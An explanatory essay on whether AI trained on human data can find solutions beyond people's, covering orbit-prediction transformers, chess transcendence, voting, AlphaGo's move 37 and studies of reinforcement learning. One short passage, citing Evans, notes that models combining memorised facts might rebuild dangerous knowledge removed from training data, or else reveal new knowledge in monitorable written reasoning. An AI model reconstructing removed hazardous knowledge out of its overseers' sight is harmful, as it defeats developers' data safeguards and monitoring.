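*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, adds that the epiplexity of simulated data can fall sharply if the learner receives the simulator's code. The engineer's AI can learn about branching channels from a simulator only because it lacks a compact description of what the simulator computes.

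### Brahe's journal and the orbit models

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives an example of a learner surpassing the source of its data. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent the late 1500s recording where the planets appeared in the sky, but he never found the laws of their motion. In the example, an AI that has read only texts from before 1602 has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards for a while. An AI that could work out when this would happen would predict the journal better, so gradient descent would strengthen whatever helped it do so. Brahe's ignorance of the laws would not limit the AI, because his journal recorded what Mars did.

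The journal did contain enough information. Johannes Kepler, who took over Brahe's data, had a circle-based theory of Mars that was wrong by at most eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's width. He gave it up because he trusted Brahe's measurements to be more accurate than that, and he went on to discover that the orbit is an ellipse. But for an AI that has to predict every kind of text, such a small error in one planet's position would add little to the total penalty. The AI might also remove most of the error with a patchwork of rules of thumb.

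Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the laws behind them. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of each star and its planets at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It did so almost perfectly, even for solar systems not seen in training (its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

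Someone who understands Newton's laws can apply them to a new question after seeing a few examples, so Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model could do the same. In one test, they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our solar system, using 1 percent of the true forces as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then looked for the formula that best described its predictions in five new samples. According to Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions followed a different formula in each sample, and none resembled Newton's. In one sample, the predicted force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model given the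 true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained on the board game Othello. The models' preferred moves were usually legal. But when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the whole board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that did not change which moves were legal. It seems to have learned about as much of the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

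The force tests were somewhat unfair to the orbit model. A planet's mass has very little effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the orbits contained almost no information about the planets' masses. By the data processing inequality, the model could not have learned much about them, whereas the comparison model received the masses directly. But this does not explain the whole failure, because the distance between planet and star can be calculated from the recorded positions. A model that had learned Newton's law should at least have predicted a weaker force at greater distances.

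These results weaken the Brahe example, because they show that a model can earn nearly all the reward for prediction without finding the laws. But they do not help the sceptic much, because Newton's laws generated every orbit in the data. The data therefore implied the laws about as strongly as data can, and the model still did not learn them. It also predicted planets far better than Brahe could. It lacked knowledge it could use on a different problem, which inventors need. To plan a flight to Mars, for example, an engineer has to know the forces on the spacecraft as well as where Mars will be.

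A different design or more computation might change the outcome. Vafa and colleagues mention that in 2023 Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with his laws of motion built in. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict rule 54 many steps ahead. With little computation, the best models seemed to rely on a growing collection of moving patterns and how they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that worked through the steps in between suddenly did better, probably because it had learned the simple rule itself.

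### Facts scattered across the training data

A discovery may also depend on facts that no single document brings together. The AI researcher Owain Evans described early experiments on this in a 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*. The models had to combine facts from memory without writing out intermediate steps.

In one experiment, his group trained models on invented facts. One was that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin. Another, given in separate documents, was that Pangolin always answers in German. The researchers then asked the models to respond as Latent AI's chatbot would, so a model had to combine the two facts to know to answer in German. At first the models failed completely. After the researchers added 300 paraphrases of the facts to the training data, the models did better than chance, but still much worse than when a single fact was enough.

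The models could not even reverse a single fact. After training on the invented fact that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, they could answer questions about who she was, but when asked who directed it, they gave her name no higher a probability than a random name. Models with 175 billion adjustable numbers failed in the same way as models with 330 million. Another group found that GPT-4 could state when famous people were born, but did barely better than chance at judging which of two people was born first when their birth years came from a ten-year range.

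Models from 2023 often failed to learn things their data plainly implied. These results are old, and Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did infer unstated facts from scattered training data and use them. The failures also disappear when the facts are in the prompt and the model can reason in writing, where even GPT-4 handled such steps easily.

Evans pointed out that both outcomes matter for safety. If models become good at combining facts from memory, they may be able to reconstruct dangerous knowledge that developers removed from the training data. If they do not, any new knowledge will have to appear first in their written reasoning, where people can monitor it.

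### Whether new theories require a leap

Some critics argue that better learning from data would not be enough, because new theories do not come from data. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine a language model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything written by then. Most of those texts placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. They argue that the model would treat the most common view as true and Galileo's as delusional. They say it would be more likely to accept Brahe's astrology, which was popular at the time. They conclude that a language model cannot go beyond its inputs.

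Felin and Holweg argue that humans make discoveries because they can hold beliefs that go beyond the evidence, which they call *data-belief asymmetry*. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that humans would never fly, since no bird heavier than 50 pounds could. The physicist Lord Kelvin also thought heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's attempts had failed in public, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew later that year. Felin and Holweg argue that the brothers succeeded because they had a theory of the problem. They divided it into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew which experiments to run.

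The 1633 example is wrong about what next-word prediction rewards. A text by Copernicus continues differently from one by Ptolemy, so a model needs to learn both systems to predict both authors. If someone asked it which system was true, it might well give the majority view, but that would not show what it could work out. Rewarding an AI instead for predicting where the planets would appear would have favored Kepler's system, however many books contradicted it. His planetary tables, published in 1627 and based on elliptical orbits around the Sun, were more accurate than any earlier ones.

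Many people have held beliefs that went beyond the evidence, and most of them were wrong. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example of flight "opportunistically". The Wright brothers also tested their ideas by measuring the lift of many small model wings in a wind tunnel they had built. Their tests support the sceptic's point about missing observations, but do not show that only a human could have made those observations. Felin and Holweg add that future AI systems might be able to reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe.

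In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses the example of Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity. This example is harder to answer because the discovery did not begin with new observations. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result, induction finds a rule from many cases and their results, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly getting better at deduction. He notes that one AI system has produced verified solutions to open research questions, which is hard to reconcile with Felin and Holweg's claim that AI models cannot solve new problems. But he argues that language models cannot make the abductive leap that led Einstein to general relativity.

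When Einstein began working on general relativity in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. An AI trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to learn from, and might have explained Mercury's drift by adding Vulcan. Einstein instead imagined that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. This led him to the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if it were given this principle and Einstein's other assumptions. He doubts that it could find the principle itself, because it has no physical experience and cannot simulate such a scene. He thinks AI systems might overcome this by experimenting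 in realistic simulated worlds.

Einstein did not need new data to think of the falling man, since physicists already knew that all bodies fall alike. His principle therefore does not support premise (a) in the one sense that helps the sceptic. Zahavy objects that prediction errors would not have led an AI to the principle, but AI systems can learn from other signals. Einstein was also troubled by a conflict between Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at a distance, and the field theories of electromagnetism. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find such a conflict by searching the scientific literature.

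Zahavy's remaining claim, that the principle required physical experience, rests mainly on Einstein's own description of how he thought. That is weak evidence that the principle can't be reached another way. Zahavy also accepts that the ARC puzzles, which require inferring a hidden rule from two to five examples, already test abductive reasoning. If a model can solve them, he thinks it still lacks the ability to invent the thought experiment.

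At the opposite extreme, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a webcam would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* objects that three frames contain too little information to single out the theory. Even if they contained enough, a mind that started with no knowledge would need many steps to reach the theory. Minds can skip steps only by reusing concepts they have already learned.

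Einstein relied on such concepts too. He worked on general relativity for about eight years, and his friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the mathematics of curved space. In 1913 the two came close to the correct equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption. Like the Moon landing, the theory resulted from many smaller steps, some of them wrong.

Few humans would pass the tests that these critics set for AI. Most scholars in 1633 rejected Galileo's view, and Kelvin was wrong about flight though he was an expert on fluids. If failing to invent general relativity shows that a language model cannot make conceptual leaps, it shows the same about almost every physicist of Einstein's time. The critics can reply that humanity needed only one Einstein, so the fair comparison is between many people and many models. Researchers can make that comparison more directly by testing models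 whose training data end before a discovery.

The data processing inequality applies to people too. Someone locked in a library could prove new theorems but could not find out whether an untested solder will survive a new coolant. To find out, the engineer's AI would have to run the test, and its rule about the pump would then apply.

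## How imitating people can produce better results than theirs

A model trained only to imitate people can sometimes outperform all of them by following their patterns more consistently than they did. This counts against premise (2), according to which an AI can find better solutions than people's only if it can depart from the patterns it learned from them. Imitation training seems to discourage such departures, because it rewards a model for matching those patterns.

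### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with chess. The researchers trained transformers with 50 million adjustable numbers to predict the written records of games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings, which estimate strength from past results. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths.

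The outcome depended on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model chooses among options. At temperature 1, it picks each option as often as the probability it assigned. At lower temperatures, it favours the likeliest options more strongly. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the model's probabilities and τ is the temperature, the usual method picks option i with probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) / (p₁^(1/τ) + p₂^(1/τ) + …).

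*Low-temperature sampling* makes a model choose its most likely move more often. Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, it plays the most likely move 66 percent of the time, and at 0.1, more than 99 percent of the time.

At a temperature of 0.001, the model with the 1000 cap reached a rating of about 1450, and the model with the 1300 cap reached about 1500. The first model's gain of about 450 points is large, since a player rated that far above an opponent can expect to score roughly 93 percent against them. Both models beat their caps only at low temperatures.

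Zhang and colleagues proved why, under simplifying assumptions. Suppose k players supplied the data, and each was equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. A model that fits the data perfectly gives each move the average of the players' probabilities for it. At temperature 1, its expected result R is then the average of theirs:

R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k)/k.

A model that imitates several players can beat the best of them if they make different mistakes and the model samples at a low temperature, which favors its most probable moves. Without the lower temperature, its results would match the players' average, which can't exceed the best player's. For example, two players might each find the best move in a position 40 percent of the time and otherwise blunder, one by losing a rook and the other by losing a bishop. A model trained equally on both gives the best move a probability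 of 0.4 and each blunder 0.3. At a low temperature, it plays the best move almost every time, although both players usually get the position wrong.

In the experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000-cap model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model was still a modest player and would probably lose more games than it won against the weakest Stockfish setting.

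The model with the 1500 cap did not outplay the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players differ less in their mistakes, and they found that moves in common positions did vary less as the cap rose. They describe a player rated 1000 as like a "noisy" 1500 player, but say a 1500 player is not like a noisy 2000 player. However, both successful models stopped near 1500, so that may just be the limit for such a small network playing without being shown the board.

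### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Low-temperature sampling works much like a vote among the people in the data. Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. With a hundred and one such advisers, it would almost never be wrong.

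The benefit disappears if the errors coincide. If all three advisers learned from the same faulty handbook and go wrong on exactly the same questions, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as each adviser alone. Voting can even make results worse. If each adviser is right only 40 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time. The designers in the engineer's archive share a habit of using straight channels, so a vote among them would favor straight channels too.

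### Choosing and combining experts

Voting is only one way an imitator can outperform the experts it learned from. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had already asked whether human performance limits how well an imitator can do. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways to do better: removing noise, selecting the right expert and generalising across what different experts know.

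To test them separately, the researchers invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by about 54,500 facts, such as where someone died or who wrote a film. The names were fictional, so no language model could already know the facts. They simulated experts with partial knowledge of this world, generated paragraphs from what each expert believed, and trained models on the paragraphs. They then measured how many facts a model could complete correctly.

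To test noise removal, the researchers made each expert right about a random 20 percent of the facts and wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts got more than 80 percent right at temperature 0, but stayed close to 20 percent at temperature 1. The correct answer can be the most common one even when most experts are wrong, because each question has many possible answers. On a typical fact, about 20 experts give the correct answer, while the other 80 are split among different wrong ones.

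People often share misconceptions about subjects they don't know well, and a vote among them then gives the wrong answer. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a metallurgist is right about 90 percent of questions on alloys and 30 percent of questions on pumps, and a pump engineer is the reverse. If each writes 90 percent of the text on their own subject, a model that matches the text at temperature 1 is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 percent of the time on both subjects, while each expert averages 60 percent across the two. The limit that Zhang and colleagues proved doesn't apply, because the experts don't contribute equally to every question. In the invented world, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their specialities.

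Generalising is harder, because no single expert knows the answer. If one expert knows only who wrote a film and another knows only which award that writer won, neither can name the award won by the film's writer. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion adjustable numbers on the single facts, which it learned almost perfectly. They also gave it 80,000 examples of linked facts, each within one expert's knowledge. When it had to link facts from different experts, it got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for a simple guess based on which names are common. More varied wording in the training text raised this to 37 percent. The model got more than 60 percent right when it could write down the intermediate step, such as the writer's name.

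Abreu and colleagues attribute the linking to a preference for simple solutions. A model could memorise every linked fact separately, or store the single facts plus one general method for linking them. The second option becomes simpler once the linked facts in training outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the complexity the method adds. This experiment had 80,000 linked facts and about 54,500 single ones, so a learner that always took the simpler option would probably have learned to link, but the actual model did so only part of the time.

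### Whether better also means unfamiliar

An unfamiliar solution is one that works but that skilled humans would almost never try. Voting makes such solutions rarer. Suppose 97 of every 100 plates in the archive have straight channels and 3 have curved ones. At temperature 1, the AI draws curved channels about 3 percent of the time. At a low temperature it almost never does, even if the curved plates cool better. The same effect can strengthen a trained restriction. If a few records show technicians exceeding the pump's rated pressure but most don't, low-temperature sampling makes the AI exceed it less often than the technicians did.

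Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. The chess models outplayed the people they imitated by being more consistent. A player who finds a sound move 80 percent of the time would get through 40 moves without a mistake about once in 7,500 games, whereas a model that always plays her most common move in each position might do it often. Its games would be far better than hers, but they would consist of moves she knows well, and a stronger player would find nothing strange in them.

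An experiment by the psychologist Eunice Yiu and colleagues, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, suggests that systems that imitate people can also miss solutions that people find easily. The researchers asked people how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove, and most chose the teapot. Five language models scored between 59 and 83 percent on questions about the usual tool, about as well as people, but did worse when the answer was an unusual object. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

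Selecting the right expert doesn't produce unfamiliar solutions either, since the expert already has the answer. Imitation can also extend a copied method to larger problems, where the answers may be new. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes models that learn from slow computer programs and then handle problems far larger than those programs could practically solve.

Combining ideas from distant fields is more promising. An AI might learn from texts on rivers how a delta spreads water through many branches, and from texts on electronics that chips overheat far from the coolant inlet. Each idea is ordinary to specialists in its field, but a cold plate shaped like a delta might look odd to both groups and still cool better than any plate in the archive.

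The experiment with the invented world supports this only in part, because each question specified which facts to link. An inventor has to work out what to combine. If two fields have a thousand methods each, there are a million possible pairs, and texts written before anyone tried them don't record which ones work. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three routes don't cover discovering new skills.

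For premise (2), this means that surpassing one's teachers and finding a new solution require different things. The chess models surpassed their teachers without departing from any pattern, but they only played known moves more reliably. The delta-shaped plate would be the kind of solution premise (1) requires, and to find it the AI would have to give up straight channels. But it could do so by applying another pattern it had learned from people, which requires much less than the faculty in premise (3), since that faculty works on any learned pattern.

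### Whether predicting people is harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that next-word prediction demands much more than human ability, because a *predictor* has to give a high probability to what a particular person actually wrote. An *imitator* would only have to produce something a person could plausibly have written.

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a list in which each line shows a hash followed by the text it came from. A hash is a scrambled code computed from a text by a formula, and for a good formula nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the text. A forger could produce a convincing list by making up texts and computing their hashes, but a predictor reads the hash first, so it would have to recover the text. The results section of a scientific paper is a more useful example.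 The researchers only had to report what they measured, but a predictor would have to foresee it. Yudkowsky adds that an actress who could imitate you down to your exact mistakes would not have to be as error-prone as you are.

People are poor at predicting text, even though they write it fluently. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Even a model with 125 million adjustable numbers beat every participant, and people who practised for about five hours did no better than the others. The gap was much smaller for tokens that were whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may have won because they store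 more general knowledge, and that they could still be poor at planning.

Critics of Yudkowsky's argument accepted that the task isn't capped at human ability, but denied that we can infer from its difficulty what a model will learn. One of them imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, yet a model trained on the game would probably just win a third of the time. The hash example has the same weakness, because gradient descent needs small improvements to build on, and partly understanding a hash doesn't improve the score. Scientific results are different. In the example of Brahe's journal, even a partial understanding of the planets improves the predictions.

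The critics also questioned the example of the actress. Nobody can predict a person's random slips, and the simplest way to predict systematic mistakes may be to repeat the reasoning that produced them. A model that learns this way would think more like the person than Yudkowsky suggests. A training task also does not determine how the learner works internally. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes this point by comparing language models with people, who in a similar sense are predictors of what they will sense next.

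A year earlier, Yudkowsky had been pessimistic about imitation for another reason. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that words only trace our real thoughts, and that no dataset can contain the thinking beneath them. For instance, the engineer's archive shows where the channels run, but not which layouts a designer rejected or why a certain bend looked wrong to her. He concluded that training a powerful system entirely by imitation of human words is "hard and probably impossible". He made an exception for a system powerful enough to contain intelligences that work out how humans think, but said such a system would no longer really be imitating.

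This exception makes the two essays compatible. Human text may show too little of human thought for a model to copy, but training a model to predict that text still rewards it for working out the rest. But for ordinary imitators, *AGI Ruin* comes close to the sceptic's conclusion (c). Its claim about words is probably too strong, because people write down some of their thinking in worked solutions, notebooks and arguments. The model in the invented world did far better once it could write a single intermediate step.

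Neither claim is easy to test on today's leading models, because they no longer learn by imitation alone. By 2024, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had called the question academic for this reason.

### What a model knows and what it writes

A predictor that learned something no human knows might never write it down. Suppose the AI has worked out that branching channels cool best, and the engineer asks it to continue an unfinished design report from 1995. The report's author would have chosen straight channels, so a perfect predictor would choose them too. It might use what it knows about cooling to predict the measured temperatures more accurately, and still never mention a better plate. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar limit for chess. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator plays no better than its teachers' average, whatever it has learned about the game.

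The chess models show that this gap is real and that lowering the temperature can narrow it. At temperature 1, a model sometimes blunders even when it has given a better move the highest probability. A lower temperature prevents most of these blunders, but it helps only where the best move is already the most likely one. This change would not get the AI to propose branching channels that hardly any designer would have drawn.

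Another way is to ask the model for a better result than any in its data. Zhang and colleagues mention the Decision Transformer, a model that learns from records labelled with their scores. When asked for a higher score than any in those records, it can sometimes achieve one. If the coolest plate in the archive kept its chip at 61 degrees, the engineer could ask for a plate that keeps it at 55. This works only if the relationship between layouts and temperatures holds beyond the examples.

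She could also give the AI the start of a text that would exist only if someone had solved the problem, such as a history of cooling from 2040 that stops just before describing the plate that replaced all others. The AI might continue with the best design it knows of. It might also treat the text as science fiction, or describe a plate that would convince most readers but fail on the test rig. Human writing contains many confident announcements of breakthroughs that came to nothing, and an AI that predicts human writing well has learned to write those too.

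Some of a model's ability may instead be visible in the text it writes. A model can reason well by predicting, one written step at a time, how a careful person would reason. Its best thinking then appears in the text, and it resembles ours because the model copied it from us. Written steps helped in the invented world, which suggests that small models, at least, rely heavily on this kind of reasoning.

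The engineer has to build or simulate a plate to find out whether it works or only sounds convincing. If she then trains the AI on the measured temperatures, the AI is no longer learning only from what people wrote and drew.

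## How search and outcome-based training find solutions no human showed

If the engineer trains her AI on measured temperatures, the training runs in a loop. The AI proposes a batch of plates, at first similar to those in the archive. A *checker*, which is any procedure that tests whether a proposed solution works, then scores each plate. The engineer's checker is a simulator or a test rig, but for other tasks it could be the result of a game or a program that verifies proofs. Gradient descent makes the AI more likely to produce plates like those that scored well, and the updated AI proposes the next batch.

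Training on successful designs can make a rare habit common. Suppose 3 percent of the AI's first proposals have curved channels, as in the archive, and 40 percent of curved plates meet the temperature target, compared with 10 percent of straight ones. If the engineer trains the AI to imitate only the plates that pass, each round multiplies the ratio of curved to straight plates by four. Curved plates make up 11 percent of the proposals after one round, 33 percent after two, 66 percent after three and 89 percent after four. Low-temperature sampling would instead have nearly eliminated them. Once most proposals have curved channels, a channel that both curves and splits is only a small variation, so the AI will sometimes propose one.

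Developers of language models often use a version of this loop that also learns from failures, called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each gets a reward r of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An answer's *advantage* is (r − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. But if all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

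### AlphaGo and move 37

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined imitation with this kind of training. Silver, Huang and colleagues described it in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). They first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted the next move correctly 57 percent of the time. They then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and reinforced the moves that led to wins. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games. Finally, they used self-play games to train another network to estimate who would win from any position.

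During a match, AlphaGo used these networks in a *tree search*, which looks ahead through possible continuations. At each position s in the tree, the search followed the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is how well the move has turned out so far in the search. P(s,a) is the probability that the network trained on human games assigns to the move. N(s) is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that humans would favour and for moves the search has rarely tried.

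Suppose c is 5 and the search has tried moves from a position 10,000 times, nearly always the obvious one, which has a P of 0.5. The obvious move's bonus has fallen to about 0.025, while an untried move with a P of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.05. If the two moves otherwise look equally good, the search tries the unlikely one. If that turns out well, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it. Human habits therefore determine which moves the search tries first, but have less influence as it continues.

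On 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, and professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. David Silver, who led the research, later reported that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing that move. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. In the game it lost, Lee played move 78, which AlphaGo had also given a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so humans can sometimes find such improbable moves too.

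Move 37 is the best-known example of an unfamiliar solution. To count as a solution, an unfamiliar move must also work, since a random move generator produces plenty of moves that no professional would consider. How often people find such a solution depends on who is trying and for how long. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, measured this in a game where players collect points by moving through a network. The best strategy is to accept early losses to reach links worth far more. Only one of the 600 people in groups without machines discovered it, while a simple learning program discovered it after practising on 1,000 networks.

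The researchers also formed 15 groups that began with some machine players, which people in the next generation could watch and copy. In nine of these groups, people in every later generation still used the strategy, even though the machines were gone. People can therefore come to understand and use some solutions that are unfamiliar at first. Go professionals have also changed how they play since AlphaGo.

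### What AlphaGo Zero changed

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without human games. It was given the rules and began by playing at random. In each position, a search guided by its network found better moves than the network did alone. Training then adjusted the network's probabilities towards the moves the search had tried most, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

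For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several standard opening sequences, then shifted to variations that professionals did not use. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* cites the two programs as evidence that human data limits an AI less than its design or available computation does. That is right for Go, but Go has known rules, and every game produces a winner and takes little computation to play, so even games between random players give useful results. Few other problems have all of these advantages.

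AlphaGo supports premise (2), since it found move 37 by departing from what its human examples made likely. It gives premise (3) little support, because it found that move without the general ability that (3) describes. Its search considered only legal moves, so it could not have set aside a rule of Go, let alone just any pattern it had learned.

### The arithmetic of exploration

Whether a search finds anything depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

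1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is about 63 percent. With 30,000 attempts, it is about 95 percent. But if each attempt has a one in a million chance, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is only about 1 percent.

Long solutions are much harder to find by blind trial. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the AI has a 1-in-10 chance of getting each one right. It would need about ten billion complete attempts, on average, to succeed once. If a checker can confirm each step before the AI moves on, the AI needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all. At one try per second, the search would take less than two minutes instead of about 317 years.

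Imitation training can help an AI find a solution that none of its human examples contain, because it makes the AI more likely to get each step right. If the AI has learned enough from people to get each step right half the time, it will complete a ten-step solution about once in 1,024 tries, even without checks along the way.

Checking steps helps only if the checker recognises a good step. In the network game, a checker that judged moves by the points gained so far would have rejected the best strategy at its first move. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) discusses the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley's more general claim that the steps towards an ambitious goal often do not resemble it. Its example is YouTube, which started as a video dating site. Stanley concludes that a search should pursue novelty rather than fixed objectives. AlphaGo instead learned to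 estimate from each position who would eventually win. This let it value a sacrifice that would help it win later, but learning to do this took millions of completed games.

To find an unfamiliar solution, an AI needs a way to check its attempts, intermediate steps that it can find and recognise, and enough computation to make the attempts. With better checking or better steps it needs fewer attempts, and with more computation it can manage with worse guesses.

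### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Outcome-based training teaches a model nothing from problems it never solves, so it might only make the model better at what it could already do. Researchers usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the model's ordinary accuracy. With a large k, pass@k shows how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

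Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained in this way with the *base models* they started from. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

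Lucky guesses might explain the base models' success, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 school mathematics problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They concluded that the training makes models produce good answers more often but does not give them new ways of reasoning. They found that *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, did expand what the model could solve.

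Studies from 2026 suggest that training can make a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt without expanding the set of problems it can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, by 2.1 points. The same training lowered its pass@64, the share solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

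Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the improvement to a small share of tokens. They had a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This changed only about 4 percent of the tokens, yet accuracy rose from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" alone produced about a third of the gain. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved more problems than the trained model, 67.5 percent compared with 61.4. AlphaGo's developers found a similar trade-off. Their search worked better with suggestions from the network trained on human games, although the self-play network was the stronger player. They suspected that this was because humans consider a more varied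 set of promising moves.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their base models and divided each accuracy gain into three parts. A trained model can finish more answers within its token limit, be right more often when it finishes, or solve problems that its base finished eight times and always got wrong. After subtracting problems that only the base solved, the third part never exceeded 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that apparently only the trained models could solve, and confirmed only five. The base models solved most of the others when given more attempts.

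Other evidence suggests that training can add abilities. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems its base model failed no matter how many attempts it made. Yang's results weaken this evidence. A later version, ProRL v2, trained for 3,000 steps, but its gain in physics at its normal token limit came almost entirely from finishing more answers. However, ProRL v2 produced two of the five new solutions that held up. Across the models in Yang's study, the length of training was only weakly related to whether a model solved new problems.

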